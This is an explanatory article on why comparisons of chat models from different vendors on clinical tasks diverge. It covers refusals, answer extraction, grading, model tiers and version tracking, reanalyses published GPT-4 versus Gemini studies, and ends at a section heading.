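# Comparing chat models from different vendors on the same clinical task: why results diverge and how to make the comparison fair

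## What a comparison of models on a clinical task measures

To compare chat models on a clinical task, researchers ask each model the same medical questions and score the replies. They do this to learn which model has better medical knowledge, which gives patients safer advice, or which a hospital should buy. More than 230 million people a week already ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

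Comparisons of chat models on clinical tasks often produce conflicting results. Studies comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Google's Gemini have reported gaps of 30 percentage points or more, not always in favor of the same model. Some of the difference reflects medical ability. The rest comes from how developers trained the models to reply, the software around them, and how researchers asked the questions and scored the answers.

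### From raw text to a finished product

A chat model is a program that writes replies to a user's messages. Developers build it in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio to a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called the model's weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information, including medical information, but does not yet work well as an assistant.

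Post-training turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. This affects how the model answers as much as what it says, including whether it names one diagnosis or five and whether it puts the answer first or last. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline, hedge or refer the user to a professional.

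Developers then add safeguards around the model, such as safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that screen requests or answers and can block them. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a classifier on Fable 5 fires, the request can pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in what is called a fallback. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not fire, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. A single test score for Fable 5 may therefore mix the work of two models, and either one could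 answer a clinical question about a toxin or a pathogen.

How a tester reaches the model also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Anyone who types a patient case into the ChatGPT app is testing the system. A researcher can get closer to the model itself by using an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that Claude's web and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the vendor, and that updates to this text do not apply to the API.

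A model's app and API can give very different results. A study of the news sources that ChatGPT cites, reported by The Decoder, found that two outlets of Axel Springer, a licensing partner of OpenAI, supplied about 13% of references in the web version and 2% through the API. The study was not a clinical test, but medical answers that draw on web sources could differ in the same way.

The same model name can refer to different versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) shows that ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept the July version. A careful study therefore names the snapshot it tested, which is a fixed version of a model with an exact identifier. One example is claude-fable-5-2, the identifier that Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give for a model launched in November 2026.

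### Three forms of clinical test

Multiple-choice exam questions ask the model to pick one option, often after a paragraph about a patient. The scorer compares the chosen letter with an answer key, which is quick and requires little judgement. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Leading models now pass medical licensing exams, and exam sets of that kind are approaching saturation, where the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

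In an open-answer test, the model reads a vignette, a short written patient case, and has to produce the diagnosis itself or judge how urgently the patient needs care (triage), with no options to choose from. For a study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers gave versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok 29 vignettes based on the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, presenting them much as a teacher might to medical students. The models tended to settle on a conclusion too early, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*.

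Triage answers range from waiting at home to calling an ambulance, so an error can assign too much urgency or too little. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, on 60 clinician-written vignettes under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 replies. The product assigned too little urgency in more than half of the simulated emergencies, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish errors that keep sick people at home from errors that send healthy people to hospital.

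Tests that score conversations by rubric, a list of weighted criteria, come closest to ordinary use. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions, and most of the conversations came from language models, not real patients, as *Medmarks* (2026) notes. Another language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. For example, if a rubric has criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, a reply that meets only the first and last earns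 14 of 20 points, or 70%.

Such percentages depend on the test's content and its scoring rule. OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, a subset built on 34 criteria that several physicians validated, and 31.4 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Both scores are adjusted for reply length. *ClinConsensus*, a separate test with 2,500 Chinese cases and 30 criteria per case, gives a zero to any reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria. If the criteria had equal weight, a reply that met nine would earn 30% under a proportional rule but zero under this one.

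### A score is a chain

Whatever the form, a test score passes through several steps between the model and the results table. For a multiple-choice or open-answer test, the chain is roughly:

$$\text{recorded accuracy} \approx a \times r \times c$$

Here *a* is the share of questions that the model answers, *r* is the share of those answers that the scoring procedure can read, and *c* is the share of readable answers that are correct. Every refusal, meaning a response that declines the question or comes back blocked with no usable answer, lowers *a*. The value of *r* depends on answer extraction, the step that turns free text into the option or value to score. Only *c* measures medical accuracy, and grading error then raises or lowers the result.

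An invented example shows how much the first two terms can affect a model's score. Suppose two models are each given 1,000 questions, and 92% of each model's readable answers are correct. Model A answers 99% of the questions, and the scorer can read 99% of its answers. Model B answers 85%, and the scorer can read 92% of them.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
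| Answered | 990 | 850 |
| Answered and readable | 980 | 782 |
| Recorded as correct | 902 | 719 |
| Recorded accuracy | 90% | 72% |

The two models are equally accurate on the cases where the scorer could compare them, but the bottom row makes Model A look like a much better diagnostician. If Model B had answered as often as Model A, with nothing else changed, it would have scored 84%. If the scorer had instead read Model B's answers as reliably as Model A's, but Model B had still refused as often as it did, it would have scored 77%.

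The bottom row shows raw accuracy, which is correct answers divided by all questions, with refusals counted as errors. Some studies instead report answered-only accuracy, which divides by only the questions the model answered. By that measure, Model A scores 91% and Model B 85%. The gap shrinks to about six points but does not close, because unreadable answers still count as wrong.

Both models scored 92% on the questions that could be scored, but calling them equal overall assumes that the lost questions are no harder than the rest, which cannot be checked from the test records. Model B lost 218 questions to refusals and unreadable answers. Its accuracy on the full set would be 72% if it had gotten all of them wrong and 94% if it had gotten all of them right. Model A lost only 20, so its range is 90% to 92%. Model B could therefore be anywhere from 20 points worse than Model A to nearly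 four points better.

The lost questions may not be typical. Safety classifiers flag questions by topic, so refused questions are unlikely to be a random sample. An answer that the scorer cannot read may be one that fails to settle on one diagnosis, and such answers may be more common on hard cases.

Grading is the last source of error. Suppose a hypothetical grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A true score of 92% then becomes 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.10, or about 88%. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, a gap between their true scores remains. The grader biases the comparison when it rejects a larger share of correct answers from one model than from the other, perhaps because of their length or style.

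Rubric scores depend less strictly on the chain. If a model refuses to suggest a dose but urges the user to go to an emergency department, its reply can still meet several criteria and may lose only some of the points.

### The claim comes first

Whether Model B's refusals should count in its score depends on what the score is for. They matter to a hospital choosing a product, because a refusal doesn't help the clinician, but they are noise to a researcher measuring how much medicine a model has learned. Evaluators therefore need to decide what claim the result should support before they choose models or cases.

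OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is organised around that idea. Published on 29 May as guidance for outside testers of models from OpenAI and other developers, it separates claims about what a system can do at its strongest, how systems compare under equivalent conditions, and how well safeguards withstand attack. Each kind of claim needs a suitable harness, meaning everything around the model in a test, including prompts, settings, tools, retries and scoring code. The playbook is not about medicine, and most of its examples come from cybersecurity and long software tasks, but the same reasoning applies to clinical tasks.

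A controlled comparison gives all models the same tasks, harness, budget and scoring, so that a difference in scores reflects the models and not a change in the measurement. OpenAI cites the example of METR, an evaluation group that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a small set of standard harnesses for every model, and it reran the models when it changed its testing software. However, a shared harness may suit one model better than another. If researchers wrote and debugged their prompt on one vendor's model, a rival's model starts at an unintended disadvantage.

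A best-elicitation comparison tests each model with the prompt and settings that draw out its best performance. These choices can change results substantially. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget on a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%. OpenAI asks testers who compare systems under different optimised setups to label the result accordingly. If a tester spends a week tuning one model and an afternoon tuning the other, the result partly reflects the difference in tuning. OpenAI classes avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. It has an interest in this position, as a vendor whose models look better under strong elicitation. The position is fair for claims about what a model can do, but it has little bearing on what an ordinary user will get.

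An as-delivered comparison tests each product as people receive it, with safeguards and default settings on. "As-delivered" is a label of convenience, not an established term. OpenAI's playbook has no category for such comparisons, and its safeguard tests concern determined attackers, not patients with everyday questions. However, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to reach a system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, guardrails and filters. The ChatGPT Health study fits this description. An as-delivered test can't isolate the cause of a gap between two products, which may come from the models, the hidden instructions, the filters or the web search. Its results also date quickly, because vendors change all of these.

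Vendors make different kinds of claims within a single document. In the August update, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which is closest to most people's use, and capability at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. Anthropic chose between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for each test, depending on whether it wanted to measure the underlying capability or the public's experience. Both companies state which setting or model they used. If a clinical study copies a number from either document without that detail, readers can't tell which claim the number supports.

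In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a second guide, *Best Practice*. The network consists of government institutes and agencies from nine countries and the European Union, and it does not sell models. The guide is its members' first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Under the same guidance, how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on the goal, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

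The rule forbids a more lenient grader for one vendor, whatever kind of claim is being made, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. A script that searches every reply for a single letter in brackets applies the same criteria to all models, yet it will lose more answers from a model whose post-training taught it to reply in full sentences. The readable share *r* therefore differs between models. The Network recommends reading transcripts partly because formatting errors and subtle refusals may not be visible in the totals.

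Models A and B would score differently under each claim. In a controlled comparison, Model A scores 90% and Model B 72%. These figures hold for that harness, but they are easy to misread unless the report also gives the share of questions each model answered and the share of its answers the script could read. In a best-elicitation comparison, the tester would revise the prompt until Model B refused less and put its answers in the place the script reads. Both models would then approach 92%, provided the questions lost to refusals and unreadable answers were no harder than the rest. In an as-delivered comparison, the refusals remain, but a person can read answers that the script cannot. If those answers were right as often as the others, Model A would give a human reader a correct answer 91% of the time and Model B 78%. If the answers instead go to hospital software that accepts only a single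 letter, Model B's score stays at 72%.

Published results can mix these claims without any indication that they do. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as a set of 525 conversations between clinicians and models. On that test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that OpenAI built for medical staff, and 48.1 as a base model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. OpenAI's base model led Anthropic's model by about one point. With the workspace, the lead was 12 points, but that figure compares one vendor's finished product with another's model, so it is neither a controlled comparison nor an as-delivered one.

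## Published gaps between GPT-4 and Gemini, and how to match the models compared

In 2024, medical researchers began publishing studies comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Google's Gemini. GPT-4 led by more than 36 points in one study and trailed by 27 in another. OpenAI and Google have since retired the models involved, so these scores can't be used to judge their current models. They still show how the choice of models can create a gap, and newer studies repeat some of the same choices.

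### Five studies and a review

The widest gap in GPT-4's favor was on questions in the style of Step 1, the first of three US medical licensing exams, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.99% and Gemini-Pro 54.46%. In *A Comparative Evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-Pro in Medical Licensing Exams*, Sussan, Sussan and colleagues (2026) sent the questions to both models through the vendors' APIs and asked for an answer with a justification. Two third-year medical students and a physician judged the replies.

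*Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in ophthalmology. In April and May 2024, the study asked ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.5 each of 120 continuing-education questions once. The questions came from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, 12 from each of ten subjects. ChatGPT-4 answered 99 correctly (82.5%) and Gemini 59 (49.2%). Doctors who use the question bank average 73%.

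Gemini refused two of the 120 questions as inappropriate, and the researchers marked both wrong. If Gemini had answered both correctly, it would have scored 61 out of 120 (50.8%), so the refusals explain at most 1.7 points of the 33.3-point gap.

The gap was much narrower in the models' written explanations. Three ophthalmologists voted on the explanations for 50 of the questions. They found incorrect reasoning in 43% of votes on ChatGPT-4's explanations and 58% on Gemini's, and possible harm in 37% and 44%. The only statistically significant difference was in missing content, where Gemini did better (30% against 43%).

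Another ophthalmology study found a smaller gap in multiple-choice accuracy. Gill, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT 4.0's Performances*, drew 260 questions at random from a review bank for ophthalmology residents and typed them into the two chat apps. After they dropped one question that used a video, ChatGPT-4 answered 148 of the remaining 259 correctly (57%) and Gemini Advanced 121 (47%), while human users averaged 65%. The abstract labels these scores text-only, but 48 of the questions came with images. On the 211 questions without images, ChatGPT-4 got 129 right (61%) and Gemini Advanced 105 (50%).

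Both apps often declined to answer at first, so the researchers told the model to pick a letter as if it were taking an exam. They had to do this for 27 questions with ChatGPT and 67 with Gemini. ChatGPT-4's score differed by 25 points between the two ophthalmology studies, more than twice the gap between the two vendors' models in this one.

Gemini scored 98% and ChatGPT-4 71% in a Mayo Clinic study, *Evaluating Large Language Model (LLM) Performance on Established Breast Classification Systems* (Haider, Pressman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 50 vignettes, ten for each of five systems that plastic surgeons use to grade breast conditions, and asked both models for the grade. A fully correct answer earned two points, and an answer that listed several grades, including the right one, earned one.

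The largest difference was on the Fischer grade, which guides the choice of technique in gender-affirming mastectomy. Gemini scored 100% and ChatGPT-4 45%. Each score is based on ten vignettes, so one vignette can change it by ten points. Judging from the published totals, ChatGPT-4 gave a fully correct answer in two vignettes, a partly correct one in five and a wrong one in three. With full marks for any answer that contained the right grade, ChatGPT-4 would have scored 70%.

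A month earlier, the same Mayo Clinic group had published the opposite result for a different task. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Emergency Plastic Surgery Decision-Making*, Borna, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 vignettes about emergencies such as burns, fractures and nerve injuries. They asked each model separately for a diagnosis and a treatment plan, with and without physical examination findings, for a total of 240 questions. Three medical professionals scored the replies from 1 to 3 against a textbook, and a 2 or 3 counted as accurate. ChatGPT-4 was more accurate in all four conditions, by 13 to 23 points.

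Gemini's refusals could explain most of ChatGPT-4's lead. Over the four conditions, ChatGPT-4 was accurate in 116 of 120 replies (97%) and Gemini in 96 (80%). Gemini replied 14 times that, as a language model, it could not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. If all 14 replies received the lowest score, which the paper does not confirm, Gemini was accurate on 96 of the 106 questions it answered (91%), and the gap would shrink from 17 points to six.

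*Comparative analysis of ChatGPT and Gemini (Bard) in medical inquiry* (Fattah, Salih and colleagues, 2025) averaged results from 11 earlier studies with 1,177 questions in total. ChatGPT scored 72.06% and Gemini 63.38%. The review covers papers published up to 20 October 2023, and Google introduced Gemini that December, so all the "Gemini" scores therefore belong to Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The ChatGPT scores come from GPT-4 in five studies and the older GPT-3.5 in six.

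The average also combines different kinds of score. In a haematology study, for example, an expert rating of 3.15 out of 5 became an accuracy of 63%. Individual results ranged from a 36-point lead for ChatGPT on 22 ultrasound questions to a 23-point lead for Bard on 91 questions about phosphorus in kidney diets. The review's confidence interval for ChatGPT's average lead is narrow, 7.77 to 9.58 points, because the calculation treats the 1,177 questions as independent results, even though they come from only 11 studies, each with its own questions and graders.

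### Checking the Step 1 study

The Step 1 study, which reports the widest gap, gives two scores that are impossible with its final set of 105 questions. Sussan and colleagues write that they collected 112 questions and removed seven that depended on an image or a table. The paper reports 54.46% for Gemini-Pro, but 57 correct answers would give 54.29% and 58 would give 55.24%. It reports 90.99% for GPT-4 Turbo, but 95 correct answers would give 90.48% and 96 would give 91.43%.

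Gemini-Pro's 54.46% is 61 out of 112, or possibly 55 out of 101. GPT-4 Turbo's 90.99% is 101 out of 111, and no other fraction with a denominator of 112 or less rounds to it. The two scores therefore have different denominators, and neither is the 105 given in the methods. The caption of the study's flow diagram gives 112 as the number of questions left after the exclusions, which contradicts the methods and does not explain the 111.

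The mismatch has a limited effect on the gap. Even if both totals wrongly included the seven excluded questions, and GPT-4 Turbo got all seven right while Gemini-Pro got all seven wrong, the gap on the 105 text questions would still be 31 points. GPT-4 Turbo would have 94 correct answers (90%) and Gemini-Pro 61 (58%).

Other figures are hard to reconcile. GPT-4 Turbo got 101 of 111 answers right, so 9% were wrong, yet the authors report logical errors in 16% of its responses, informational errors in 4% and statistical errors in another 4%. These percentages can't be shares of its ten errors either, because 16% of ten is not a whole number. Each model's reported rate of correct reasoning also matches its accuracy score to the second decimal (90.99% and 54.46%), so the reasoning measure seems to add nothing.

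Sussan and colleagues describe Gemini-Pro as an improvement on an older model they call "Gemini". The older model scored higher, at 66.28%, but on a different set of questions, from June 2022. It is also unclear which model this was, because Pro was one of the first Gemini models Google released.

The paper leaves out several details that a reader would need to interpret the gap:

- **Snapshot and date.** "GPT-4 Turbo" could refer to at least three versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two preview snapshots, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview, and in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user identifies gpt-4-turbo as an alias for a snapshot dated 9 April 2024. The authors name none of them and do not give the dates of their tests. OpenAI shut down both previews on 26 March 2026, 11 weeks after the paper appeared.
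- **Refusals.** The authors give no count and do not describe the API's safety settings. The settings could matter, because Gemini Pro's default filters blocked some sensitive topics. If Gemini-Pro's score was 55 out of 101, then 11 of the 112 questions are missing from its total, and refusals would be one possible reason.
- **Unreadable answers.** The authors do not report any. They were probably rare, since people and not a script judged the replies.

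A larger test from the same period suggests a smaller gap. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (Pal and Sankarasubbu, 2024) tested Gemini Pro on MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 questions drawn from US licensing exams. Gemini Pro's best score was 67.0%, against 81.4% for GPT-4, a figure taken from earlier published work. GPT-4's lead was 14 points, compared with 37 in the Step 1 study. The two Gemini results don't flatly contradict each other, because the questions differ and chance alone could move the Step 1 score of 61 out of 112 by about nine percentage points either way. GPT-4's lead over Gemini Pro looks real, but the Step 1 study is weak evidence for its size.

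### Flagship against mid-tier

Part of that lead came from comparing models of different tiers. Vendors sell models in several sizes, or tiers, which trade ability against speed and price. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) presented the first Gemini generation in three sizes: Ultra, the largest and most capable; Pro, for a wide range of tasks; and Nano, for phones and other devices. Developers could use Pro from 13 December 2023, but Google held Ultra back until the following year for further safety checks. Researchers testing Gemini through the API in those first weeks could therefore use only Pro, the middle tier.

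The closest OpenAI counterpart to Gemini Pro was GPT-3.5 Turbo. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported that both models cost $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. The paper compared the models using identical prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, including medicine. Gemini Pro scored 65.2%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%.

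Google's own figures show the same ordering by tier. In its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, close to GPT-3.5's 70%. Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so GPT-4 led Ultra by less than three points and Pro by almost 15.

The "Gemini-Pro" in the Step 1 study was probably this first Pro model, judging by the name and the January 2024 question set. If so, Sussan and colleagues compared OpenAI's flagship with a Google model that cost a tenth as much or less. They nonetheless describe the pair as the newest versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and do not mention that a larger Gemini existed.

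Scores can vary more between one vendor's models than between vendors. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers reported 91.1% on MedQA for Med-Gemini, a medical version of Gemini. That is 24 points above the 67.0% that Pal and Sankarasubbu found for Gemini Pro, and one point above the 90.2% that other researchers reached with GPT-4 and specialised prompting. Gemini could therefore trail GPT-4 by 14 points or more, or roughly match it, depending on which Google model a study used.

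The five head-to-head studies paired the models in different ways:

| Study | OpenAI side | Google side | GPT-4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, API | Gemini-Pro, API | +36.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini Pro 1.5, Google's developer platform | +33.3 |
| Borna and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini, version not given | +16.7 |
| Gill and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 app | Gemini Advanced app | +10.4 |
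| Haider and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, paid | Gemini, free | −27 |

Tier accounts for part of this pattern. GPT-4's smallest lead came against Gemini Advanced, Google's subscription product, which the company first announced as Bard Advanced and said would start with Gemini Ultra. In the last row, though, Google's free model beat OpenAI's paid, most advanced one by 27 points. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this difference in tier, which can't have caused Gemini's lead and may have reduced it. A higher tier doesn't guarantee a better score on a narrow task with ten vignettes per grading system.

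Their paper also dates Gemini's release to March 2023, nine months before Google introduced the model, which shows how easily researchers can lose track of which model they are describing.

Recent studies still compare models from different tiers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared Kenyan clinicians with five models on 507 vignettes. The OpenAI models included GPT-4.1 and o3, a reasoning model, while the only general-purpose Google model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's lighter, faster line. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* compared Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on ten vignettes. Claude lost no points, Gemini lost one and GPT-4o-mini lost three. Because the OpenAI model was a "mini" version, these scores are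 not a fair ranking of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Spread within one vendor

The best evidence on how much models from the same company differ comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026), which tested 21 models from five companies on 29 vignettes from the Merck Manual. Each vignette unfolds in stages, as a real case might. The model first proposes possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), then chooses tests, settles on a final diagnosis and plans treatment. Most questions ask for every option that applies. Each model went through every vignette three times, which gave 16,254 responses in total.

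Nine medical students scored the responses against the manual's answer key, with one student per response. A response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. On the differential diagnosis, the models' failure rates under this rule often exceeded 80%. Overall accuracy was still between 0.81 and 0.90, presumably because partly correct responses earned some credit.

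The researchers' main measure is not accuracy but a score that they call PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five domains (the four stages plus miscellaneous questions) on the five spokes of a radar chart and join the points. The score is the area of that shape divided by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies, in order around the chart, are $a_1$ to $a_5$, this works out as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\left(a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1\right)$$

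A model with the same accuracy in every domain therefore gets a PrIME-LLM score equal to the square of that accuracy, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. This squaring explains most of why PrIME-LLM scores are more spread out than raw accuracy, though Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as a sign that raw accuracy hides differences in reasoning. Squaring the accuracy range of 0.81 to 0.90 gives 0.66 to 0.81, about as wide as the published PrIME-LLM range of 0.64 to 0.78. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

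The score also depends on the order of the spokes. For example, a model with perfect accuracy in three domains and 0.5 in the other two scores 0.65 if the weak domains are neighbors on the chart and 0.60 if they are not.

PrIME-LLM scores are therefore best read as a ranking. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where many of the researchers work, gives scores from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4 and GPT-5. The paper's abstract also puts Gemini 1.5 Flash last, but its results section puts Claude 3.5 Haiku last.

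Google had models at both ends of the range, so the spread among its own models was nearly as wide as the spread across all five companies. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro were in the top cluster with Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and many of the differences within that cluster were not statistically significant. OpenAI and Anthropic also had models near the bottom (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and newer ones near the top. Differences between the company averages were not significant, and the researchers advise against choosing a model by its vendor.

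Release date can also matter more than tier. Gemini 3.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model from a higher tier.

Models optimised for reasoning, meaning to work through intermediate steps before answering, scored clearly higher than the others, averaging 0.76 against 0.67. Most of the reasoning models were also newer, so their age may explain part of the gap.

### Rules for matching models

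The fair way to match models depends on the claim being tested. To find out which company has the strongest medical model, researchers should compare each vendor's most capable public model on the day of testing. To find out what patients get for free, they should compare free products. A hospital with a fixed budget may prefer to match on price. Any of these choices is defensible if the researchers state it and apply it to every vendor. Haider and colleagues used a different rule for each vendor, comparing one's best paid product with the other's free one.

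Tier names are a poor guide for matching models because their meaning changes over time. In its current list of shutdowns, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. Google's range has also grown since Ultra, Pro and Nano. According to its API release notes, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon, which it calls its most capable model, in October. If a paper called either of them simply "Gemini", readers would be as unsure which model was tested as they were with the early studies.

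The models should also have been released at about the same time. If one vendor releases a new model a month before the test and the other a month after, the result may reverse before the paper appears. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting a cutoff date in advance, testing all models within a few days, and rerunning the test on newer models before publication.

Researchers should also access every model the same way, through either an app or an API. Gill and colleagues did this by typing every question into both apps. Rao and colleagues used a web interface for three OpenAI models and APIs for the others, which they list as a limitation.

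A vendor can also change the model behind an identifier during a study. According to Google's release notes, gemini-3-pro-preview has pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro since 9 March 2026. Since 8 October, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who started a study of Gemini 3.7 Flash in September and finished it in late October would have mixed two models without changing any code. It is safer to use a dated identifier where the vendor offers one, and to save the model version that the API returns with each reply.

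Reasoning settings are harder to match. Some models always reason before they answer, while others do so only when the user turns the feature on. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning off to test the "base models". Under this rule, OpenAI's o1 still reasoned but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is optional, did not, yet they counted both as reasoning models in the analysis. Running each model at its default reasoning setting and again at its highest would show how much of a gap depends on the setting.

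The same rule on web search should apply to every model. In a test of medical knowledge, all models should run without search, as they did in the study by Rao and colleagues, because a model that can search may find the published answer. A comparison of the products as delivered keeps each one's default search setting.

Finally, a study should include at least two models from each vendor, such as the flagship and a lighter or older model, so that readers can compare the gap between vendors with the gap within each vendor. If GPT-4 Turbo leads Gemini Pro by about as much as it leads GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap mainly reflects model tier. In the MMLU test by Akter and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo led Gemini Pro by 15 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13. The Step 1 study included GPT-3.5 but tested it on different questions, so readers can't make the same comparison there.

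All of this has to happen while the models are still available. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives 24 September 2025 as the retirement date for the last snapshots of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues published their results on Gemini 1.5 Pro five months later. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, eight months after *JAMA Network Open* published the study in which it scored among the highest. Once a snapshot is retired, other researchers can check a result only if the original team has saved every prompt, setting and full reply.

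## Differences in training and the choice of cases

Two models of the same tier and release date can disagree about the same patient because their developers trained them on different text and rewarded different kinds of answers. The cases researchers choose determine how much of this difference appears in the scores. In a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*, Gemini scored three points higher than GPT on exam questions but nine points lower on health conversations.

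### How training could change an answer

A model's medical answers can depend on when its training data end and which countries the text comes from. Since 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended mammograms from age 40, while the NHS in England sends its first invitations from age 50. If a vignette asks whether a 42-year-old woman is due for breast screening, a model trained mostly on British or older American text may say no, which would be wrong according to an American answer key.

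Models also differ in their post-training. If a developer rewards replies that list several possible diagnoses and ask about warning signs, its model should do well on rubrics that give credit for those things. The same kind of reply can lose points on a test that accepts only one diagnosis.

The large vendors usually publish a cut-off date for their training data, but not which medical sources they used, in what proportions, or which clinical answers they rewarded during training. So when a paper attributes a difference between GPT's and Gemini's results to their training, that explanation is usually conjecture.

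In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. The paper suggests that medical training may have drawn on too narrow a set of texts or made the models forget general skills. It also notes that the models differed in generation, scale and overall capability, so the results can't show that medical training is ineffective.

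*PsychiatryBench* is less cautious and attributes the strengths of MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma 3 model, to training on biomedical text. MedGemma averaged 78.5% on psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It did well on multiple-choice questions (87.4%) but scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequential questions, while the best general models reached about 96%. Comparing MedGemma with plain Gemma 3 could test the paper's explanation. The comparison with Gemini can't, because those two models differ in size and many other ways.

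The evidence on language is firmer, because researchers can hold the question constant and change only the language. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on the same 1,000 medical items in nine languages. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy on the multiple-choice and logic tasks was about two to four points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, but 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 in Zulu. Between the higher-resource languages and the lower-resource group (Thai, Swahili and Zulu), accuracy fell by 1.9 to 5.5 points for five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and by 13.6 to 20.8 points for three medically trained models. A test in Zulu would therefore show a far wider gap between these two groups of models than the same test in English.

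### Comparisons that isolate training

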